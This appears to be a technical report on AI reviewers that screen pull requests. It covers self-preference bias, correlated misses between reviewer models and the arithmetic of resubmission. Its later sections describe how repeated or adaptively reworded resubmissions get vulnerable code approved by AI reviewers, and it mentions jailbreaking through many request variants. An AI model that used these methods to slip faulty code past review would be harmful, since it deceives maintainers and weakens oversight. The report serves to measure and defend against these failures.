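Tests of self-preference may overstate how much models favour their own work. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then sometimes choose its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier papers on self-preference and found that this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. Half of the reported results lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained. Models can also be biased against their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured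 their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on its own work.

In code review, the layout of the conversation can also affect how a model rates its own patch. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to write patches for real GitHub issues and then rate them for correctness. They measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model saw its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings rose most for wrong patches. Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference.

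A screening program that starts a new conversation for each pull request avoids this problem, but a coding agent that approves its own work at the end of a session does not. The 0.99 doesn't show how accurate a screen would be, because Khullar and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The wrong Django patches that Shen and colleagues used had all passed such tests.

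### Missing the same faults

Most of the large studies of correlated errors test models on questions rather than code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which may explain part of the agreement.

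Kim and colleagues then graded models using a judge model's own answers as the answer key. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so the grades were too high for models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Favouritism could not have caused this, because the judge never saw whose answers were being graded or gave an opinion on them. Correlated errors can therefore produce what looks like self-preference.

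Goel, Strüber and colleagues' results in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) have the same ambiguity. They had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong, and separately measured how similar each pair's mistakes were. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship). The researchers call this affinity bias. But the judges had no answer key, so a judge prone to the same mistake as another model would mark that model's wrong answer correct without favoring it. This could produce at least part of the result. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

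The evidence on code is more mixed. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that language models' coding errors cluster tightly, while human errors are spread widely. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs by different models often had the same underlying fault even when they failed on different inputs. But the faults were concentrated in particular models. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions that ran too slowly in the same way, and the strongest models avoided that fault. So the trend towards more similar mistakes in multiple-choice tests may not hold for code. Both studies also looked at writing code rather than reviewing it, and a model can catch mistakes in review that it would make when writing.

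### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. At r = 0 a miss by one says nothing about the other, and at r = 1 they miss exactly the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the probability of a double miss if the reviewers are independent. The second term, the covariance, adds the double misses from their tendency to fail together.

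| Each reviewer misses | Both miss at r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of faults | 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 45% of faults | 20% | 28% | 33% | 45% |

With p = 0.10, adding an independent second reviewer cuts the misses by a factor of ten, but adding one with r = 0.5 cuts them by less than half. The 45% row uses the miss rate that Shen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort. At that rate, two fully independent reviewers would still both pass a fifth of the wrong patches.

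If the first reviewer misses a fault, the probability that the second also misses it is p + r(1 − p), which is the formula divided by p. With p = 0.10 and r = 0.5, that is 55%. The same calculation works for an author and a reviewer if the author counts as the first to check the code. A reviewer that catches 90% of faults in general would then catch only 45% of those that a similar author leaves in.

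Choosing unrelated models does not reduce r to zero, because some faults are hard for everyone. Suppose one fault in ten is hard, and a reviewer misses 55% of the hard faults and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. If two such reviewers have nothing in common except which faults they find hard, 3.25% of faults will get past both of them, which makes r = 0.25.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports counts that we can use to estimate r for real reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A Claude reviewer in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Claude and GPT-5.4 therefore both missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent,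 which gives r ≈ 0.31.

Across repeated runs, even the worst mixed pair found more of the errors (44.7%) than the best Claude pair. But on the 29 items where both comparisons were possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

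The results for programs alone give less reason to prefer an outside reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of the planted errors and Claude found 36.7%, but 46.9% of Claude's findings matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 also had the original request in this comparison, and Claude did not. Song's study is a single-author preprint that used an automatic matcher to count the errors found, and Claude's original review outputs no longer exist. So 0.31 is a rough estimate for one pair of models on mostly non-code material.

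*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 between agents that check code for different kinds of problem. Giving two reviewers different jobs may therefore also lower r, but the study measured how often the agents agreed, which isn't quite the same as how often they miss the same faults.

### When the other model is weaker

If the two reviewers have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the probability that both miss a fault becomes

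p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author and a reviewer from the same model family each miss 10% of possible faults, and that the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5. Then 5.5% of faults get past both. An outside reviewer that misses 40% of faults, with r = 0.1, also lets 5.5% through. It matches the reviewer from the author's family, despite being four times as likely to miss a fault, because its misses are nearly independent of the author's. At r = 0.3 it would let 8.4% through, only slightly better than the 10% with no reviewer.

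A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If either of two reviewers can stop a pull request, and each wrongly stops 10% of sound ones, together they stop 19% when r = 0 and 14.5% when r = 0.5. Reviewers whose errors are less correlated catch more bad pull requests but also reject more sound ones. Pairing one of the original reviewers with an outside model that wrongly stops 30% of sound pull requests would raise the total to about 36% at r = 0.1.

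In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which one model was clearly weaker. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in OpenAI's Codex tool) and tried every pairing of writer and reviewer. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned a final program instead of a verdict.

GPT-5.5's drafts solved 71.6% of the problems. That figure rose to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, and to 89.7% when Claude reviewed them. Claude's drafts solved 91.4%, and its own review left that unchanged. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three failing programs but broke 13 working ones, lowering the figure to 82.8%. A screening model that misjudged the same 13 programs would have rejected working code instead of breaking it.

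These results reflect the reviewers' strength as programmers at least as much as their independence. A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite a program can solve the problem from scratch, and Claude was the better solver on these problems. GPT-5.5 also repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so a reviewer can catch most of the author's mistakes even when both are the same model. Chen and colleagues found a similar link between writing and judging code. Across their 11 models, accuracy at writing short programs had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy at judging them.

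A weak outside model can also look usefully independent partly because it finds few errors. In Song's experiment, the findings of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, had a 36.5% overlap with Claude's, the lowest Song reports for any reviewer. Two Claude sessions had a 52.2% overlap. Part of the reason for the difference is that Gemini found only 20.0% of the planted errors, compared with an average of 27.1% for Claude.

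A project should therefore choose a reviewer mainly on its measured error rates, and use the model family to decide between candidates of similar accuracy. It should check which model each product runs, since differently named products may run the same one. A less accurate model from another family can still be useful for adding comments, because a mistaken objection does less harm than wrongly closing a pull request.

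An open-source project usually can't choose a reviewer unrelated to every author, because its contributors use many different agents. If it uses two good reviewers from different model families, at least no author will share a family with both. To check whether the second reviewer is worth adding, the project can run both on the same set of pull requests it knows are unsound and count how many both miss. It will need a large set, because a few unlucky cases could change the answer in a small one. If each reviewer misses 10%, a set of 100 should produce only one double miss if their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), and five or six if r = 0.5.

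## How repeated attempts multiply false acceptances

The error rates so far describe one verdict on one submission. But a contributor can resubmit a rejected pull request, and an agent can do so within minutes. Even if a screen works tolerably on first submissions, most of what it accepts may be unsound after enough resubmissions. How quickly this happens depends on how independent each new verdict is of the earlier ones.

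### Five verdicts instead of one

In an illustrative example, a screen receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are sound, and passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The first round lets through 90 sound submissions and 90 of the 900 unsound ones, so half of what a maintainer reads is sound, compared with a tenth without the screen.

Now suppose that contributors keep resubmitting each rejected item until it has had five verdicts, and that every verdict is independent of the earlier ones. The screen keeps an unsound item out only if all five verdicts go against it, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that the item passes at some point is therefore

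1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 41%.

If the false acceptance rate is a, the probability that an unsound submission passes at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. About 369 of the 900 unsound submissions eventually pass, along with practically all of the sound ones. The maintainer now has 469 submissions to read instead of 180, and only 21% of them are sound.

The screen's accuracy stays the same from round to round, but most sound items pass early and leave the pool. After one round, the rejected pile contains 10 sound items and 810 unsound ones. The second round passes 9 of the sound items and 81 of the unsound ones. That leaves one sound item among the 730 entering the third round, so nearly everything that passes from then on is unsound.

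A pass multiplies the odds that an item is sound by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a rejection divides them by 9. Items arrive at odds of 1 to 9, so one that passes on its first try has even odds of being sound. If it passes on its second try, the rejection and the pass cancel out, and the odds are still 1 to 9. If it passes on its third, they are 1 to 81. A maintainer who sees only "passed" can't tell these cases apart.

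Resubmission also corrects some of the screen's mistakes. Of the 10 sound items that the screen wrongly rejected, 9 pass on a second attempt, and an honest contributor with a good patch has every reason to try again. Whether the project should welcome resubmissions depends on the base rate of sound submissions. With only 100 sound items among the 1,000, maintainers would read 81 unsound items in the second round to find 9 sound ones, and those 81 readings would be wasted. If 750 were sound, the second round would pass about 68 sound items and 23 unsound ones, which would be a good use of a maintainer's time.

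### When some faults are easier to miss

The 41% figure assumes that each unsound item has a 10% chance of passing on every attempt. But a project would also measure a false acceptance rate of 10% if one unsound item in ten always passed and the other nine never did. In that case, 90 unsound items would pass in the first round, and resubmitting the rest would get none of them accepted. A project cannot distinguish these two cases by running the screen once over a test set.

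Real screens probably lie somewhere between them. A patch with an obvious syntax error may have almost no chance of passing, while one with a subtle fault in a rare case may pass more often than not. A convenient model draws each item's chance of passing from a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) does the same for problems of varying difficulty. With the parameters 0.1 and 0.9, the average chance is still 10%, but about 62% of unsound items have less than a 1% chance of passing, and about 8% have a better than even chance.

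The first round still passes 90 unsound items, but these are mostly the ones with high chances, and the ones left behind are harder to get through. After n rejections, an item's expected chance of passing next time is 0.1/(1 + n), so it is 5% on the second attempt and 2% on the fifth. The probability that all five attempts fail is

(0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × (3.9/4) × (4.9/5) = 79%,

which means that 21% of unsound items pass, or about 189.

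| Verdicts allowed | Unsound items passed, equal chances | Passed, Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Passed, fixed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3 | 244 | 156 | 90 |
| 5 | 369 | 189 | 90 |
| 10 | 586 | 234 | 90 |

If the chances of sound items vary in the mirror-image way, about 98 of them pass within five rounds, and the sound share of what passes is 34%. That is better than 21% but still well short of the 50% that the project measured. (Two verdicts on the same item have a correlation of 0.5 under this distribution, in the same sense as the correlation between two reviewers above.)

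Studies that let a model attempt a problem many times and check whether any attempt succeeds give good evidence that the chance of success varies between problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of real GitHub issues from SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved 82%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) makes a similar comparison for Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics. The model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had that chance, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but they solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

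*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of every attempt failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts on a single problem, but much more slowly when averaged over many problems. After a while, most of the remaining failures come from a few problems that are almost never solved. If the problems' success rates per attempt follow a Beta distribution, the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls in proportion to k raised to the power −α, where α is the distribution's first parameter. If unsound pull requests passed a screen at rates that followed this distribution with α = 0.1, halving the number that had never passed would eventually take about a thousand times as many attempts.

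They found this pattern in mathematics problems and also in jailbreaking, where people send a model many variants of a harmful request until it answers one. Jailbreaking is closer to our subject, since the aim is to get past a safeguard. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, was an exception because it had no requests that it reliably refused. It answered every harmful prompt within the number of attempts allowed, and the average success rate of attacks on it rose much faster than for the other models. A screen therefore holds up much better against repeated attempts if it reliably stops some kinds of unsound work than if it is merely unlikely to pass any given item.

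Iyengar ran 80,403 contest programs against the tests published with each problem. For most problems, no wrong programs passed, but for a few, many did. These results come from tests, not a model's judgments, so the exact distribution probably doesn't apply to a screening model.

A project can get a rough idea of where it stands by adapting the double-miss test for two reviewers to a single screen, running the screen twice on the same unsound submissions. If the screen's verdicts are fixed, every submission that passes the first time will also pass the second.

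### The same code again

In the simplest case, someone closes a rejected pull request and opens another with the same text. If the verdict is fixed for a given text, this gains nothing, and the right-hand column of the table applies. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it choose the most probable word every time, but in practice this reduces the variation in verdicts without eliminating it.

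*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a judging model's verdict changed between repeated trials of the same question (the flip rate). Setting the temperature to zero lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdict on one question still flipped half the time. Both models are small and now old, and the questions weren't pull requests.

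In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with real pull requests. Their tool uses a language model to judge whether a pull request contains evidence that someone checked the change. They scored 19 pull requests three times each at temperature zero. Only five got the same overall score each time, and the scores of ten varied by at least a full point. One part of the tool uses a fixed rule instead of the model, and its result never changed. Taking the majority of three model verdicts reduced changes from 21.1% to 17.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Dautovi and Wu did not isolate the cause, but the order in which a busy server groups its calculations can alter rounding errors, which can change a close decision.

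So resending the same text can turn a rejection into an acceptance. The uneven-chance model fits this best, because the screen gives clear cases the same answer every time but may change its answer on close ones. A project can keep the verdict from changing by storing it and returning it whenever the same text arrives, although a contributor can get around the simplest version of this by changing one character.

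Extra verdicts raise the false acceptance rate when contributors use them, but can lower it when the project does. A contributor who submits an unsound item up to five times needs only one favourable verdict. If the project itself runs the screen five times and takes the majority, the item needs three. If each verdict independently has a 10% chance of passing the item, it gets through 41% of the time in the first case and 0.9% in the second. This improvement depends heavily on independence. Under the Beta distribution, the majority of five still passes 8.4% of unsound items, barely fewer than a single verdict does, because most of the items that pass are ones the model would pass repeatedly.

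In Iyengar's tests with real judges, majority voting raised the acceptance of wrong answers on one set of questions and lowered it on another. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judging models, and taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. In the long run, a majority vote lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. The project has to measure whether this happens with its own screen.

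More evidence from a common source has the same weakness. *Verification Trap* (2026) looked at programming tasks with a false premise, where the model checking the candidates also wrote the tests. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 reduced wrong selections by at most about three percentage points, and on one benchmark not at all. Thirty tests of the calendar library are no better than five if they all assume that every fourth year is a leap year.

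### The same code in new words

A contributor can also rewrite the description without changing the code, or just rename variables and rearrange comments. These changes don't fix the fault in an unsound submission, so any increase in its chance of passing only harms the project.

The result depends on how much the model's verdict relies on presentation. Dautovi and Wu's comparison of 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests suggests that this reliance can be considerable. Their tool scored the agents' pull requests higher on evidence of checking, but the agents also linked an issue more often (29.7% of cases, against 11.6% for people) and included tests more often. Adjusting for these features and for size shrank the score gaps by 34% to 60%. This is only a correlation, and the tool agreed poorly with human raters. Still, a contributor could plausibly get a better score by adding an issue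 link and leaving the code unchanged.

If the contributor rewords haphazardly, the uneven-chance model is again a reasonable description, but the chances are probably less uneven than for identical text because the screening model reads slightly different text each time. If a fault is plain from the diff, the screening model will reject most versions however the contributor describes them.

If someone reads the model's objections and rewrites the description to answer them, the attempts are no longer independent, and the chance of passing may rise with each one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it rises from 10% to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The chance of passing within five attempts is then 68%, so about 611 of the 900 unsound items get through. The 41% calculated for independent attempts is therefore not an upper limit against an adversary. The next section covers experiments on how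 approval rates changed over successive rounds.

### New code for the same problem

When a contributor revises the code, an unsound submission can become sound, so none of the table's columns applies. At one extreme, each revision is a fresh attempt. If p is now the chance that a new version is sound, and r is still the false rejection rate, then a given version passes with probability q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a, the same formula as before. The chance that at least one version passes within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A version that passes is sound with probability p(1 − r)/q, regardless of k. Iyengar proves a more general version of this result and calls this probability a precision ceiling.

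With the numbers from the start, p, a and r are each 10% and q is 18%. If 1,000 contributors each make up to five fresh attempts, about 629 of them get something through, split evenly between sound and unsound work (about 315 each). Resending the same code with independent verdicts gave 100 sound and 369 unsound. Revision therefore triples the sound work that passes and slightly reduces the unsound work, even though contributors in this example learn nothing from being rejected. Honest contributors do learn something, so they should do better than this.

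But the sound share has stayed at 50%, and more attempts will never raise it. This is the main finding of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which much of the later work on imperfect verifiers builds on. The paper studies letting a weak model retry until its program passes some tests, as a cheaper way to get good code. If the tests accept some wrong programs, retrying can't reduce the share of accepted programs that are wrong. So if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than the weak model's accepted programs are, the weak model can't catch up with any number of attempts.

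Stroebl and colleagues screened programs with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then used much more extensive tests to find out which accepted programs were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and gradually for others, such as Code Llama. Models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that still need a tenth attempt are mostly hard ones, for which the models write mostly wrong programs.

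Their simplified model, with values based on Llama 3.1 8B, shows how quickly this can happen. The AI succeeds in 87% of attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. Wrong programs make up 16% of those accepted on the first attempt, 42% of those accepted only on the second, and 58% of those accepted only on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it's best to give up after two attempts. In the experiments with real programs, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

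Someone who is harmed when a wrong program is accepted has good reason to give up early, but a contributor who benefits from any acceptance has no reason to stop as long as another attempt takes little effort or money.

Two studies use "false positive rate" for different things, which makes them seem to disagree about better models. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong and found it higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted and found it higher for stronger models, at 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Both findings can be true. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of programs right and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes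 so few wrong programs. Iyengar's measure is what this report calls the false acceptance rate, and its rise fits Li's finding that judges pass more of the failed patches from better coding agents. Each time an unsound patch is submitted, it is therefore more likely to be accepted if a better agent wrote it.

### Many agents on one issue

Popular issues attract several agents at once, each working for a different person. Every pull request is a first attempt from its own account, but the issue still receives many attempts. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of writing a sound fix, and the screen makes the same errors as before. The chance that at least one sound fix passes is then 61%, and so is the chance that at least one unsound fix passes.

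This calculation treats the agents as independent, which they are not. Iyengar looked at 175 agent systems on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found 26 issues that none of them resolved and 67 that fewer than 5% resolved. If twenty agents attempt an issue like that, all twenty fixes are probably wrong. The chance that at least one passes is 88% if the screen judges them independently. That chance is lower if all twenty agents make the same mistake, because the screen is then more likely to pass or stop all the fixes together. The expected number of unsound fixes that pass is two in either case, so a maintainer's average reading load doesn't improve.

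Duplicated effort seems to be common when agents don't coordinate. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) reports an experiment in which 78% of completed work repeated a teammate's task. The figure fell to zero once the agents had a shared list of tasks and a way to reserve them. The researchers built the tool that provides this list, and agents belonging to strangers have no such list. Duplicates also appear on GitHub, including in the sample of unmerged pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read. Several attempts at an issue can be useful to a project if a maintainer compares them, but the project loses that advantage if a screen judges each one separately and the first to pass goes forward.

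### What a stricter threshold can do

A project that expects repeated attempts can raise the score a submission needs to pass. To keep the false acceptance rate over five attempts at 10%, the rate for each attempt has to be about 2%, assuming independent verdicts. The higher threshold could also reject more sound submissions, for example by cutting the share that pass from 90% to 60%.

With one attempt each, 60 sound and 18 unsound items pass. The reading pile is 77% sound, but the project has turned away 40 good submissions. With five attempts each, 99 sound and about 86 unsound items pass, which is slightly better than the original screen did with one attempt (90 and 90). A strict screen that people can retry therefore works much like a lenient one that allows only one attempt. The added harm falls on contributors who accept the first rejection and leave.

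Iyengar measured the same trade-off on agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one patch per issue, submitting only patches that a judging model rated at 0.5 or higher lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no other patch to submit. A method that picked the threshold from a small labelled sample used no judge with one patch per issue, a lenient threshold with two patches, and a stricter threshold with four or more.

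Strictness makes more sense as attempts increase because a later attempt can correct a false rejection, whereas a false acceptance usually ends the process. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found this asymmetry while studying how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. On the hardest set, giving more attempts to the problems most likely to be solved raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Gains of this kind persisted when the check rejected 20% of correct answers but nearly disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones. When correct work is rare, even a false acceptance rate that looks low lets through too many wrong answers.

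How many good submissions a stricter threshold rejects depends on how well the model's scores separate sound from unsound work. If the scores for the two overlap a lot, the project will lose most of its good submissions before it gets the false acceptance rate down to 2%. The threshold also suits only the number of attempts the project planned for. At 2% per attempt, someone who sends an unsound submission fifty times has a 64% chance of getting it through if the verdicts are independent, so a project can't choose a sensible threshold without counting or limiting attempts.

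## What happened when rejected changes were sent again

How much resubmission weakens a real screen depends on what contributors do after a rejection. Researchers have studied honest revision, where the contributor tries to fix the fault, and hostile revision, where the contributor wants the change approved with the fault still in it. The reviewer's feedback affects the outcome in both cases, so the attempts are not independent.

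### Revising in good faith

A coding agent that learns only that its patch failed will usually fail again. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result from *SWE-Review*, a July 2026 study of how agents revised 100 correctly rejected patches. When agents received only the verdict, 8% of the revised patches resolved the issue, compared with 21% when they also received an explanation.

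That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it would matter a lot to a maintainer. The screen in the earlier example passes 10% of unsound work and stops 10% of sound work. If 8% of revised patches are sound, 44% of those that pass the screen will be sound. If 21% are sound, 71% of those that pass will be. Even with an explanation, 79 of the 100 patches failed.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9% of a sample of rejected agent pull requests. Agents also seem to rarely revise a pull request successfully on their own. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged agent pull requests and found 28 in which the agent addressed a reviewer's feedback without human commits. Copilot or Devin had written 27 of those. Longer discussions don't seem to help much. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 19.1% of conversations ended with a related code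 change after a person replied to an AI agent, but only 7.2% did after one more exchange. Part of that drop is probably because people settle the simple points first.

Revision can also ruin a good patch. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to keep revising even when their code was already correct. When the agents had an up-to-date trace of how their code ran, 82.0% had a correct patch after the first revision and 67.3% after the second. By the third revision, 16.0% had produced a correct patch and then lost it. With only an up-to-date pass-or-fail signal, fewer were correct after the first revision (70.0%), but fewer lost a correct patch later (8.0%).

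*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) seems to contradict this, since at most 2.9% of the rounds in its experiment made the code worse. But its agent stopped as soon as the code passed the tests, so it could not spoil a finished patch. A screen that wrongly rejects a sound pull request removes this protection by giving the agent a reason to change correct code. The earlier calculation that nine out of ten wrongly rejected items pass on the second attempt assumes that the contributor resubmits the code unchanged.

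### Keeping track of a fault

A reviewer who sees a pull request for the second time has to check which earlier faults remain and look for new ones. Suppose the first version of the leap-day fix still crashes on 29 February, and the second stops the crash but has no test. The reviewer should drop the objection about the crash and keep asking for the test if it was part of the original request.

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 review tasks from real pull requests, with an average of 3.8 rounds each. For every round, they recorded whether each fault was new, still open, resolved, or back again after an earlier fix. They then asked seven models to find the faults and state the status of each one.

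Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, finding 63% of the faults, and about 58% of the faults it reported were real. When a model found a fault, it got the fault's status right 44% (Qwen3 Max) to 80% (Haiku 4.5) of the time. Multiplying Haiku's detection rate by its status accuracy suggests that it found and correctly tracked about half of all the faults, compared with about 15% for Qwen3 Max. Stronger models have come out since, so a project could probably get better results now.

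The model's mistakes about a fault's status mostly hurt honest contributors. In 56% of these mistakes, the model treated a resolved fault as new or still open, so a contributor who had done what the reviewer asked would get the same objection again. In only 16%, the model made the more dangerous mistake of calling an open fault resolved.

A model can also let a fault through by not mentioning it. Four programmers sorted these misses by cause. They attributed 25.1% to the model losing track of a fault from an earlier round, 15.2% to its treating a partial fix as complete, and 6.5% to its accepting the developer's claims without checking the code. Together, these causes account for nearly half of the misses, and they matter more when a change is resubmitted than when it is first submitted.

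Most models also did worse in later rounds. Haiku's F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were real, fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.53 in the sixth. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while GLM-4.7's hardly changed. Pull requests that need six rounds are probably harder to begin with, so forgetting may not explain the whole decline.

MCR-Bench provides little evidence about hostile contributors. Every pull request in it was eventually merged, and the listed faults are the ones that human reviewers raised. Roughly three dozen of those faults (0.63%) are security problems.

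### Approval of code that was still vulnerable

Gong and colleagues tested reviewers against contributors seeking approval for code they knew was vulnerable. The study used 159 vulnerabilities that developers had already disclosed and fixed. The researchers counted an approval only if a working test confirmed that the code was still vulnerable.

Claude Sonnet 5, the main reviewer, had approved still-vulnerable code in 6.3% of the cases after one round and in 20.8% after five. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, the figure after five rounds was 15.7%. When resubmissions changed only the wording, the figure with Sonnet 5 was between 1.3% and 8.2%. When the contributors received only the verdict, with no location or explanation, it was 11.9%.

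The first-round rate is far below the 45% to 78% that Shen and colleagues measured, but their wrong Django patches had all already passed one set of tests. Models may also spot publicly known vulnerabilities more easily, because they may have learned about them in training.

If each attempt had an independent 6.3% chance of approval, 27.8% of changes would be approved within five attempts. Approvals grew more slowly than this formula predicts. The table assumes that contributors resubmitted every rejected change.

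| Round | New approvals | Share of cases still unapproved | Approved so far | Prediction from independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.3% | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.1% | 22 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.9% | 26 | 28 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0% | 30 | 36 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.3% | 33 | 44 |

Approvals kept up with the prediction for two rounds and then fell below it. The most likely reason is that some vulnerabilities are much easier to miss than others, and the reviewer approved most of those early. If the chances of approval followed the same kind of Beta distribution as before, with an average of 6.3%, the total after five rounds would be 13.6%. The measured total is almost exactly halfway between that and the predicted 27.8%.

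Differences in the changes' chances of approval can't explain the second round, because on their own they would make approval less likely after every rejection. Instead, the approval rate rose from 10 out of 159 to 12 out of 149. The contributors had feedback by then, which may have offset the effect. The rise could also be luck, since the two rates are not reliably different.

Sonnet 5 started a new session each round, but it could read the earlier reviews on the pull request and was told to verify that earlier concerns were resolved, which may also have slowed approvals. The reviewer might not have that history if a contributor opens a new pull request from another account, so the slowdown may not occur in a project that treats every pull request as new.

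The five-round total on its own is weak evidence against independence. With only 10 approvals in the first round, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 3.5% to 11%, so independence predicts that between 16% and 45% of changes would be approved within five tries. The measured 20.8% is within that range. But at a constant rate, about 14 of the 33 approvals would have come in the first two rounds and 19 in the last three, and the actual split was 22 and 11.

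The reviewer approved 33 cases under full feedback and 19 under verdict-only feedback, a statistically significant difference. All 19 were among the 33. But the verdict-only runs used about a seventh as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as the full-feedback runs, so part of the gap may come from how much text the models processed rather than from the information in the feedback.

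### What stricter review added

Gong and colleagues tried stricter reviews on the 33 cases that default review had let through. The four reviews that relied on ordinary review information stopped 18 to 23 of the 33. The table shows how many cases were still unapproved after each round.

| Review | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, original run | 23 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
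| Claude Fable 5.1, same instructions | 26 | 23 | 18 | 18 |
| Required scan by static-analysis software | 22 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole change rechecked every round | 28 | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Root cause of the vulnerability checked | 26 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The stricter reviews also let more changes through when they were resubmitted. Rechecking the whole change stopped 28 cases in the first round, but six of those got through by the third. A project that tested this review only on single submissions would have overestimated it. None of the four reviews let any more cases through after the third round, which is encouraging, but 33 cases are too few to show that no more would get through.

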